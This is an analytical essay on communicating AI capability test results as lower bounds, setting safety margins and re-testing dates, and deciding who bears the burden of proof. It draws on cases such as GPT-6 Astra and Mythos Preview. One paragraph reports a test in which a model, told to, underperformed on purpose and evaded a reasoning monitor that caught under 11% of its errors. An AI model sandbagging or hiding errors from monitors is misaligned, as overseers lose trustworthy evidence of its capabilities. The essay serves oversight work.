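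When the writer has only one sentence, it should include the most important limit along with the result, since people who copy a headline finding rarely copy the paragraph below it. One possibility is "A pre-release version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a small, undefended test network in 3 of 10 attempts, and more computing would probably raise that figure."

AISI's summary similarly concluded that the model is "at least capable of" attacking small and weakly defended company systems where it already has access. Here "at least" applies to a kind of target, and a reader can see what the next harder kind would be. A month later, AISI explained in one sentence how to read one of its time-horizon results. The sentence gives the test set-up, the token budget, the model, the 80% success rate and the 16-minute task length, and restricts the claim to tasks similar to those in the test. It is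 long, but removing any of those details would change the claim.

### How often the details are missing

Most published research gives readers something closer to the first version. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 4,757 full academic papers for the date of the evaluation and found it in only 18.4%, including 28% of papers on medicine and 5% of papers on coding. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed tool use. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested, and none of the 705 education papers did. The overall share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

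Even the model a paper tested can be hard to identify. Gringras and Salahshoor classed 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, a model from 2022 and 2023. Only 174 of the 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others named only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume an early one.

In an invented but typical case, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. Even if the study measured everything correctly, a health official who reads only the newspaper or the abstract doesn't learn the test conditions and may wrongly rule out a risk or a benefit.

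Several small omissions can add up to a large one. If nine weak settings each reduce a model's performance to 95% of what it would otherwise be, and their effects are independent, together they reduce it to 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each reduces it to 90%, the result is 39%. Real settings interact, so these figures aren't suitable for correcting a score, but they show why a reader can't assume that missing details are minor.

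The audit has limits. A language model did most of the reading, full texts were available for about a quarter of the papers, and academic papers may leave out more details than government test reports do. Gringras and Salahshoor also say they don't know whether the missing details would have changed any particular result. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. A completed checklist is too long for the main text of a briefing, but it can go in an annex, and the writer can move any settings that would change the reader's conclusion into the main text.

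### One sentence for every score

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes the stock caveat that evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". It explains that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolds could reveal more capability than the tests did. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published 21 months earlier, has almost the same list but calls the tests a lower bound for "potential risks". The newer wording is better. The older wording claims too much, because a good test score doesn't guarantee any harm in the world.

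The sentence is true of capability tests in general, but it describes every result in the chapter the same way, even though some scores could rise much further than others.

| Astra's result | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| 63.33% on tacit laboratory knowledge | Counting refusals as successes adds 27 points and takes the score past the threshold |
| 41.36% on errors in published protocols | Counting refusals as successes adds 4 points and leaves the score below the threshold |
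| 100% on ExploitBench | The score can't rise, and Astra may have seen the flaws in training |
| 0% on protein binding | The previous model scored 7.6% |
| 13.13 on predicting virus evolution | Lower scores are better on this test |

The last row shows that the sentence can be wrong if read literally, because a lower score there means a more capable model. Astra had to predict which mutations would appear in a virus that infects bacteria, and the score measures its error. Astra scored 13.13, and OpenAI's threshold for concern was 9.40. Better elicitation would reduce the error, so 13.13 is an upper bound on the error that the model could achieve. A version trained not to refuse had already scored 12.58. An official who read 13.13 as a lower bound would think the error could only be higher, which would make the model look safer than it might be.

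The list of reasons also omits sandbagging. When testers told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They also told it to avoid detection, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the previous model's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra underperformed because it was told to, so this isn't evidence that its real scores are too low. But an official weighing a reassuring score should know that the check for sandbagging is weak.

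OpenAI gives specific information for many individual tests, including the refusal-adjusted scores and the warning about ExploitBench. A briefing writer should use those details instead of the general sentence.

METR's findings in the o1 system card are a good example of a specific caveat. On multi-step computer tasks, an early version of o1 with a simple scaffold seemed to do worse than the best public model. After METR adapted the scaffold, o1 did better than the public model had with the simple scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still did not consider this result a good upper bound, because its first changes had produced a large gain, it lacked information about the tool formats o1 had trained with, and it judged about 70% of the remaining failures likely to be spurious.

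An official can use that last figure to estimate roughly how large the gap is between the score and the model's capability, and to see where it comes from. Suppose a model fails 50 of 100 tasks, and 70% of the failures are spurious. Fixing all the spurious failures would raise the score from 50% to at most 85%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a model that uses its tools correctly may still fail for another reason.

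### Two numbers side by side

Organisations that count war deaths have a similar problem. They can confirm some deaths and have good reason to think there were many more. In June 2022 the UN human rights office published figures for civilians killed in Syria between March 2011 and March 2021. Its sources had documented 143,350 deaths, each with at least a full name, a date and a place. The office estimated a further 163,537 statistically, for a total of 306,887.

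The estimate is based partly on how much different lists of victims overlap. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names appear on both. If the lists are independent, the second list contains half of the people on the first, so it probably contains about half of all victims. The total is then about 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 names, which leaves about 200 people on neither. The UN's calculation used more lists and a more complicated model, because real lists often share sources.

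Publishing both numbers lets readers use the documented deaths if they distrust the statistics, or the estimated total if they need the likely scale of the killing. Readers also don't have to guess how far the true number might exceed a count reported as "at least."

The Syrian figures also show why each number needs a label. In September 2021 the same office had reported 350,209 identified people killed in the conflict, including fighters, and called this a minimum. Anyone who compared that count with the later total of 306,887 without reading the labels would think the death toll had fallen.

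Testers can use the same layout. For the model that scored 30% in the earlier example, the briefing could say:

> The model solved 30% of tasks in testing, with 10 million tokens per task. Its projected score with 80 million tokens per task is about 42%, if each doubling of the budget keeps adding four percentage points.

The comparison is limited because the deaths in Syria had already happened, so the statisticians were estimating a fixed number. A model's future score depends on what people build and how much they spend, so the second line needs an "if". When nobody has made a projection, as with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the second line should read "not estimated". Leaving that line out would suggest that the measured figure is the most the model can achieve.

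### How much alarm is justified?

People can draw different conclusions even from a carefully worded finding. The Decoder led with what Mythos Preview had done and kept the words "weakly defended" in its headline. Tom Quinn covered the same AISI test in Digit under the theme that "the jury is still out", and stressed that AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Both accounts are fair, but they would leave readers with different levels of concern.

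Technical readers noticed the budget. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) passes on Drew Breunig's argument that if more tokens keep producing more exploits, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on using them. This conclusion is useful, and nobody could have drawn it from "3 of 10", but it depends on the curve continuing to rise.

The May results led to a plainer misreading. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities within a month of its launch. If Epoch AI is right about the versions, Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from the start, and the change in May was in which version AISI had tested.

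Beyond AISI's test, the argument over Mythos was mostly about tone. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* said the model "saturates" all existing tests of offensive hacking, although the version AISI tested in April didn't finish a simulated network. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped", mainly because the test conditions and the role of humans weren't clear. Wiblin responded to criticism that he had been too alarmist in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put himself at "50/50".

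Epoch AI made the question easier to answer by separating the ability to find flaws in software from the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. For the second ability, it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the increase may partly reflect more effort spent searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already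 very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

The people who called Mythos a leap and the people who called it overhyped both had good evidence. Some were discussing different abilities. Others were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly, or using benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Naming the ability and the model version in a briefing would have settled much of this disagreement, though it won't settle every argument about how alarmed to be.

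Comparisons usually inform an official better than adjectives do. "A leap in hacking ability" doesn't show how large the improvement is, while "22 steps on average, when the next best model completed 16" does. "About 20 hours of work for a human expert" puts the task in familiar terms. Any urgency is best stated in the sentence about the decision, so the official can see what it applies to.

### Common faults

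| Faulty wording | What goes wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can hack company networks" | It names no model and drops the conditions | "Claude Mythos Preview took over a small, undefended test network" |
| "The model has a success rate of at least 30%" | Ten attempts can't establish that | "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts" |
| "The model could not complete Cooling Tower" | A failure in one test becomes a fixed limit | "The model did not complete Cooling Tower in this test" |
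| "The model got twice as good in a month" | It compares two versions, and luck may explain part of the difference | "A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts" |
| "Real-world performance may be higher or lower" | It is true of every test | "More computing would probably help the model, and active defenders would probably hinder it" |

The third fault is easy to commit. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview "could not complete" Cooling Tower, though it added that this was within the limits of the evaluation. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed it.

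Writers also go wrong by adding a caveat for each misreading. Once there are three or four, readers skip them all. Changing the main sentence usually works better. If people keep assuming that the test network had defenders, calling it "an undefended network" corrects the mistake, while a paragraph on the limits of simulations may not.

### A quick test of the draft

The writer can check a draft in ten minutes by asking someone who doesn't work on AI to read it once. The reader then says from memory what the AI test found and what would change that finding.

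For the full Mythos version, a good answer to the first question is something like "It took over a practice network about a third of the time, but nobody was defending it." The exact number matters less than the lack of defenders. For the second question, the reader might mention a bigger budget, a newer version of the model or a test with defenders. Any two of these would be enough.

A reader's wrong answers show which sentence to fix. If a reader says "It can break into companies", they have missed the conditions, which should move into the first sentence. If they say "It fails most of the time, so it's fine", they haven't realised that attackers can retry. If they can say only that the result "might be worse", the draft probably has a stock caveat where the estimate should be.

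## Setting a safety margin and a date for re-testing

Company policies and some laws require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. A test score reported as a lower bound can show that a model has reached this threshold, but further evidence is needed to show that the model is below it.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 60. If testers report that a model can score at least 70, better elicitation could only raise the score further, so they can stop improving their prompts. They should spend the time checking that nothing inflated the score and that 60 on this test marks the dangerous ability. If they report a score of at least 40, the model's true ability could be on either side of the threshold. Testers allow for this with a safety margin, which is the gap they keep between a measured score and a threshold in case the score rises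 later.

With a safety margin, a test can place a model above the threshold, safely below it, or too close to it to tell. For most of August 2026, GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability was too close to tell. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds. It then extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, more tests had confirmed the Critical level by 1 September. If the company had waited for confirmation, Astra would have run with less monitoring for about three weeks.

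### How to build a margin

The simplest margin is a fixed number of points. With a threshold of 60 and a margin of 15, safeguards start at 45. A company can commit to this in advance, and anyone can check whether it kept its word. But 15 points may be far too many on one test and too few on another. A larger token budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and almost nothing on HealthBench. Scores can also rise by more than the whole margin from one model to the next. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that on a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, its lower threshold, in hacking.

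Developers who are about to train a larger model may prefer to set the margin in training compute. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In its log of such changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. A sixfold buffer may also have been too small, because Davidson and colleagues found single improvements to finished models that helped as much as increasing the training compute more than twentyfold.

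Testers can instead set the margin by extending the curve of score against token budget, as in the earlier projection from 30% to 42%. This margin is specific to the model and test, but it covers only the gains from using more tokens.

Testers can also create a margin by putting more effort into the test than an attacker is likely to. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors working as a red team, a group that plays the attacker. They would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each would probably be more skilled. If this team can't get a dangerous result, the testers hardly need to add points to the score for what a lone terrorist could do with today's methods. An official can check the claim by asking how many people worked on the test, for how long and with what access.

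### METR's proposal

METR (2024) includes a margin in its example protocol for testing whether models could do serious harm on their own. The developer runs the tests, combines the results into one score, adjusts the score for gains that could come later, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold.

METR wants the margin to cover later gains from the developer, which may keep improving the model before the next round of tests, and from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. If it wants to train a model with four times the effective compute, it has to ask whether it could safely hold the larger model's weights. If it wants to publish the weights, it has to allow for whatever fine-tuning other people might do.

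METR's attempts to improve GPT-4 agents give a first idea of how large the safety margin should be. They added 8 points to the score of a version that OpenAI had already trained well, but METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain, and its *Resources* describes predictions based on this work as very approximate. A margin of 8 points therefore looks more like a minimum than a safe default.

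### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 40 on a hacking test, and the threshold is 60. Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds six points, and fine-tuning adds ten. If an attacker has k times the testers' budget, the projected score is

40 + 6 × log₁₀(k) + 10 (if the attacker can fine-tune the model).

| Assumed attacker | Projected score | Compared with the threshold |
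|---|---|---|
| Same budget as the testers, no fine-tuning | 40 | 20 below |
| 100 times the budget, no fine-tuning | 52 | 8 below |
| 10 times the budget, with fine-tuning | 56 | 4 below |
| 100 times the budget, with fine-tuning | 62 | 2 above |

The verdict changes with the attacker, even though the model and the test are the same in every row. Solving the formula for k gives the budget an attacker would need to reach 60. Without fine-tuning, it is 10 to the power 20/6, or about 2,150 times the testers' budget. With fine-tuning, it is 10 to the power 10/6, or about 46 times. If each run cost the testers $10, an attacker would pay about $21,500 per run without fine-tuning and $460 with it. Few criminals would pay $21,500 for one attempt at one task, but many could pay $460. So the most useful question for the official to ask may be whether outsiders can fine-tune the model.

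A projected score of 62 does not prove that the attacker would succeed. If each tenfold increase added five points instead of six, or fine-tuning added eight instead of ten, the result would be exactly 60. The formula also assumes that the two gains can be added together, but a fine-tuned model might make better use of extra tokens, or fine-tuning might fix the same failures that extra tokens fix. Testers can check this assumption by running the fine-tuned model at two token budgets.

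The score also depends partly on chance. If the 40 came from 40 successes on 100 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 49. Adding 12 points for the larger budget gives 61, so the attacker with 100 times the budget could pass the threshold even without fine-tuning. Testers should start from the low end of the range when they report "at least", but they have to start from the high end to claim that a model is below a threshold. Under METR's rule, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers either rerun all the tasks until it doesn't, correcting for the choice of when to stop, or treat the model as above the threshold.

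### The companies' current policies

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" as its safety margin. They are set to give a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level, early enough that the model won't cross that level between assessments. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

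Google's April 2026 text does not state how large the safety buffer is, so an outsider cannot work out whether a given score is inside it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an almost identical earlier passage 25% for how it takes later gains into account, and asked which improvements the company had considered and what forecasts it had made.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no numerical margin. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, in which it either argues that the risk is acceptable or admits that it is high. This lets Anthropic weigh evidence that no single score captures, but it gives officials less to check because they have no number fixed in advance to compare the results with.

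*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but it applied the existing version to GPT-6 Astra the following month.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra and biology

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model. A model reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the whole process of making a known or new threat without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

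OpenAI compared Astra with "indicative thresholds" on four tests of laboratory knowledge. It based three of the thresholds on the performance of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and the fourth on experts' most common answers. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI treated the model as High.

It described this as a precaution, because beating experts on written questions doesn't prove that a model helps novices in a laboratory. Studies of people doing laboratory work could still change the conclusion. Until then, treating Astra as High seems right to me, because the scores are lower bounds and two of them are well above their thresholds even without adjusting for refusals. The remaining doubt is about what the tests measure.

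For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered gene-therapy viruses will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

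OpenAI concluded that Astra is not Critical because none of the results crossed its threshold. That conclusion needs a margin, since better elicitation could improve any of these results. On the first test, a simple open model scores 0.288 and Astra scores 0.528, which is about three quarters of the way from the open model's score to the threshold. An official would want to know how far fine-tuning on similar data could raise Astra's score.

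Some evidence also supports OpenAI's conclusion. The previous model scored 0.529 on the same test, so the new model did no better. The other three results are much further from their thresholds, and for these OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse. But the thresholds are uncertain, since OpenAI calls them preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. SecureBio found that Astra was among the first models to design usable proteins within the time and computing limits of its test. On this evidence, I would accept "not shown to be Critical", but not "shown to be below Critical".

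### What a claim of inability has to show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, lists what testers must show before claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

1. They have identified the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, and have left no substantial risk untested.
2. The tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and the testers can explain why it failed. A fault in the test is not the reason.
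3. Skilled researchers with realistic resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training. They at least fine-tuned it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.
4. The testers have forecast how much further training and elicitation will improve the results before the next full test.

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected that it might be unable to rule out a risk for a long time, even without clear evidence that its models were close to the threshold.

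Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in 2025 that the companies' reports mostly fail to support their safety claims. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the company's biology tests, yet OpenAI judged it to be below High without explaining how the scores led to that judgement. If o3 was closer to High than OpenAI thought, the ceiling that Wallace and colleagues claimed for gpt-oss is less reassuring, because it rests on a comparison with o3. An OpenAI model also solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI considered this too low to indicate a dangerous level of ability, but didn't specify what score would be high enough.

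Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' elicitation was weak. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's score for the next version, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. This gain of 0.03 between versions was a tenth of the 0.30 gap between the two teams' results for Sonnet 3.6. Adding a safety margin of 0.25 to Anthropic's score for Sonnet 3.6 would have more than doubled it, but the total would still have been below METR's result. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

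The charge relies on elicitation examples that Stein-Perlman called cherry-picked, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison. A badly supported claim can also be true. Meta's first hacking tests greatly understated what models could do, but Stein-Perlman agrees that the model in question wasn't dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.30 on RE-Bench. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk so that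 the decision would not rest on that judgement alone.

OpenAI's report on Astra addresses part of the criticism by giving a threshold for each biology test and explaining where it came from. Readers can now see which result would have changed the verdict. It is still unclear how much real help a model at the threshold would give an attacker.

### Models with public weights

If a company keeps a model on its own servers, the margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test. If testers then find that a new scaffold adds 15 points, the company can restrict access, add monitoring or withdraw the model. Redwood Research recommends this approach of testing against today's attackers and repeating the test as their methods improve.

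The approach fails when anyone can download the weights. A later test may still warn defenders, but the company can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them. So the margin has to cover every gain that anyone will make for as long as people use the model. Redwood Research doubts that any red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that a company that releases the weights may find it impossible to show that the model's safeguards hold, because people can easily remove them by fine-tuning.

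In the invented example, a company might reasonably keep offering the model with a projected score of 52 and test it again in six months. Publishing the weights would be much harder to defend, because once the weights are published or stolen, fine-tuning alone would take the attacker with 100 times the budget past 60.

### When to test again

A test result needs an expiry date, because an official may otherwise rely on it long after the evidence has changed. Some events should move that date earlier.

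- **New tools or scaffolds.** If a public scaffold improves similar models by more than the margin allows, the testers should try it on this one.
- **Cheaper computing.** A fall in price lets the same attacker buy a larger budget.
- **Public fine-tunes.** Someone may publish a version of the model with better hacking skills or without its refusals.
- **Evidence from use.** A real attack, or a user who completes a task that the model failed in testing, is direct evidence that the score was too low. Google plans to use what it learns from monitoring its models after release.

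The worked example shows how to calculate a re-testing date. The attacker with 100 times the testers' budget and no fine-tuning is at 52, eight points below the threshold. At six points per tenfold increase in budget, closing that gap would take about 22 times as much computing. If the price of computing halved every six months, the same money would buy that much in a little over two years. But a public fine-tune worth ten points could put the attacker over the threshold within a day, so the date needs to come with a list of events that would trigger earlier re-testing.

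Anthropic at first required a full round of tests every three months, but found that its teams concentrated on finishing on time instead of improving the tests. In October 2024 it began requiring them after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. It used calendar time because it could not measure those improvements directly. Under the current policy, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For some risky models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so.

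The right interval also depends on how fast new models improve. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A developer who chose a six-month interval based on the first estimate would need to test about every three and a half months to allow the same growth between tests.

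### Same model or newer version?

When a score rises, the official needs to know whether the same model improved or a newer version replaced it. If the same model does better with a new scaffold, the earlier test missed some of its ability, and the testers should widen their margins for similar models. If a newer version does better, the earlier result may have been accurate, and the new version needs its own assessment. For example, Mythos Preview's better result in May came from a newer version, so it doesn't show how far AISI had underestimated the first one.

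Testers can separate the effect of the new set-up from that of the new model by running the old model again in the new set-up. Suppose the old model scored 40 in the old set-up and 47 in the new one, and the new model scores 58 in the new set-up. Of the 18-point gain, 7 points come from the set-up and 11 from the new model. Without the score of 47, an official might attribute the whole gain to progress in AI, or to a failure of the first test.

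Companies often release several versions under one name, so the expiry conditions should specify the exact version the testers used. Google checks new versions after each round of further training and repeats the full assessment if a version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for its safety.

### The cost of a margin that is too wide

A very wide margin will rarely leave a dangerous model without safeguards, but it will also put safeguards on harmless ones. A legitimate biologist may run into refusals like Astra's, and if the model isn't really at the High level, those refusals bring no benefit.

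Safeguards also require money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some of this followed a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, so caution about Astra's test scores doesn't account for all of it.

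Comparing the cost of safeguards with the harm they would prevent helps in choosing the margin's width. Let p be the probability that the model is actually above the threshold, H the harm that the safeguards would then be expected to prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if p × H is greater than C. If they cost $10 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, they are worth having at any probability above 1%. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which justifies wide margins. Margins that wide would be wasteful if the only concern were that a model might help people write slightly better spam.

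Wide margins can also fail to distinguish between models. In 2024 METR offered a very cautious rule that a model scoring below one hour on its scale of task length was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute. On a related scale, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was 11.3 hours. A one-hour limit would now flag every leading model, so it wouldn't help an official decide which of them needs attention first.

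METR often suggests responding to an early warning by pausing to build a better test before paying for expensive safeguards. Google allows itself to move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the critical level. Both approaches lower the cost of false alarms, but they also let a company that wants to release its model replace an inconvenient test with an easier one. METR warns about this pressure. Independent experts should therefore examine the new test and its results, and the company should keep the safeguards in place until they finish.

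## Whether the framing shifts the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is missing. A company that must keep its safeguards in place until independent experts have checked a new test bears this burden, so the safeguards stay while the answer is unknown. If the company may instead drop them until the experts object, the burden falls on the experts, and the company can release its model without the safeguards in the meantime. The test results can be identical in both cases.

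Calling a score a lower bound can seem to shift the burden of proof onto the developer, because a low score is no longer strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. Whether it does depends on what people mean by "burden of proof".

### Four questions in one phrase

- **Who has to produce evidence?** Somebody must run the tests, pay for them and hand over the results.
- **Who has to persuade?** One side has to convince a regulator, a court or the company's own board.
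- **How strong must the proof be?** "Plausible", "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt" can give three different answers on the same evidence.
- **What happens by default?** If the evidence settles nothing, the model is either released or held back.

The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. A law could make developers publish every test result and still leave the government to persuade a court that a model is dangerous. In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, working mainly from what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Supplying this evidence didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to persuade METR before releasing the model.

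Who has the burden of proof matters little if the standard is "more likely than not". In the earlier example, a model that failed a poor test still had a 41% chance of having the dangerous ability. A government that had to show the ability was probably present would fail, and a developer that had to show it was probably absent would succeed, so the model would be released either way. Under a 95% standard, whichever side had the burden would fail, as it would at any probability between 5% and 95%. That range probably includes most of the hard cases.

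A demanding standard also requires a very good test. Starting from even odds, a test that doesn't find the ability lowers its probability to 5% only if the test detects the ability, when present, about 95% of the time. If other evidence has already reduced the probability to 10%, a detection rate of 53% is enough. So a developer who must meet a high standard needs evidence from outside the test too.

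In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capability by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and the attempt failed. METR still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on having seen the model choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, and on the results fitting the trend from earlier models.

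### The argument for a shift

1. A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.
2. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.
3. So whoever wants to release the model must supply something more.

The asymmetry Barnett and Thiergart describe is real. A low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so it gives weak reassurance. But it doesn't follow that the developer must supply more evidence. Someone could accept the same facts and reply that a low score doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, so whoever wants to stop the release must supply more evidence.

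To put the burden of proof on the developer, the argument needs another premise, such as "if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the company should hold it back". That premise is a value judgement about who should bear the risk from the remaining uncertainty. It places the risk on the developer and its customers, who lose the use of a model that may be harmless, while the opposite premise places it on the people the model might harm.

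Three good reasons support the cautious premise, but they justify different policies. The developer has the model, the logs and the staff, so it can investigate more easily than anyone else. That is a reason to make it run the tests, but it doesn't settle what an official should do when the tests are inconclusive. The developer also earns the profit while others may suffer the harm, which is a reason to make it persuade someone other than itself. Finally, some releases can't be undone, which supports a cautious default much more strongly for published weights than for a model the company can withdraw within hours.

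Barnett and Thiergart hope that worrying results will build support for restricting some kinds of AI development until developers can justify their safety claims more rigorously. In an earlier paper, they asked developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. An official could require this without restricting development, because a requirement to state assumptions is a duty to produce evidence, while a restriction on development changes the default.

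Under the lower-bound framing, a developer that already had to prove safety can no longer do so with a low score. If the government had to prove danger instead, the developer loses nothing, because it never needed the low score.

### Objections and replies

Test scores are lower bounds for every model, even GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and often lost track of its subject within a few paragraphs. If "the score could be higher" were enough to demand more evidence, officials would have to demand it forever, since no test result could disprove that claim. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

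The remedy is to name the attacker, the budget and the period. For the invented model that scored 40 against a threshold of 60, the developer could write:

> Before July 2027, a skilled criminal group that spends 100 times our token budget but does not fine-tune the model will not score 60 or more on this test.

This claim can be shown to be false. If another team gets 61 in March under those conditions, the developer was wrong, and an official can remember that when reading its next claim. But the official should choose the attacker, or at least approve the choice, because a developer who picks its own will be tempted to pick a weak one.

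A second complaint, that nobody can prove an absence, is true only if the absence has to cover every set-up that anyone might ever build, and regulators seldom ask for that much. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a certain side effect, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for similar patients on the same dose over the same period. The regulator approves the drug on that limited claim. A claim about a model goes out of date faster than one about a drug, because a better scaffold can make the model more capable after it has been tested, so the period the claim covers matters more.

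Naming an attacker doesn't help if the worry is that a model might act on its own. The developer then has to argue from the model's general abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, and those arguments are much harder to test.

Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws hurts more than the company, because it also delays the people who would have fixed those flaws. Anthropic avoided part of this delay in April by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Officials can default to limited, monitored access, which is easier to defend than full release or none when nobody knows how large the risk is.

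The last objection is that even a score well above the threshold may be weak evidence that a model could cause harm, for instance if the test network had no defenders. If test scores prove neither safety nor danger, one can reasonably ask why they should shift the burden of proof in either direction.

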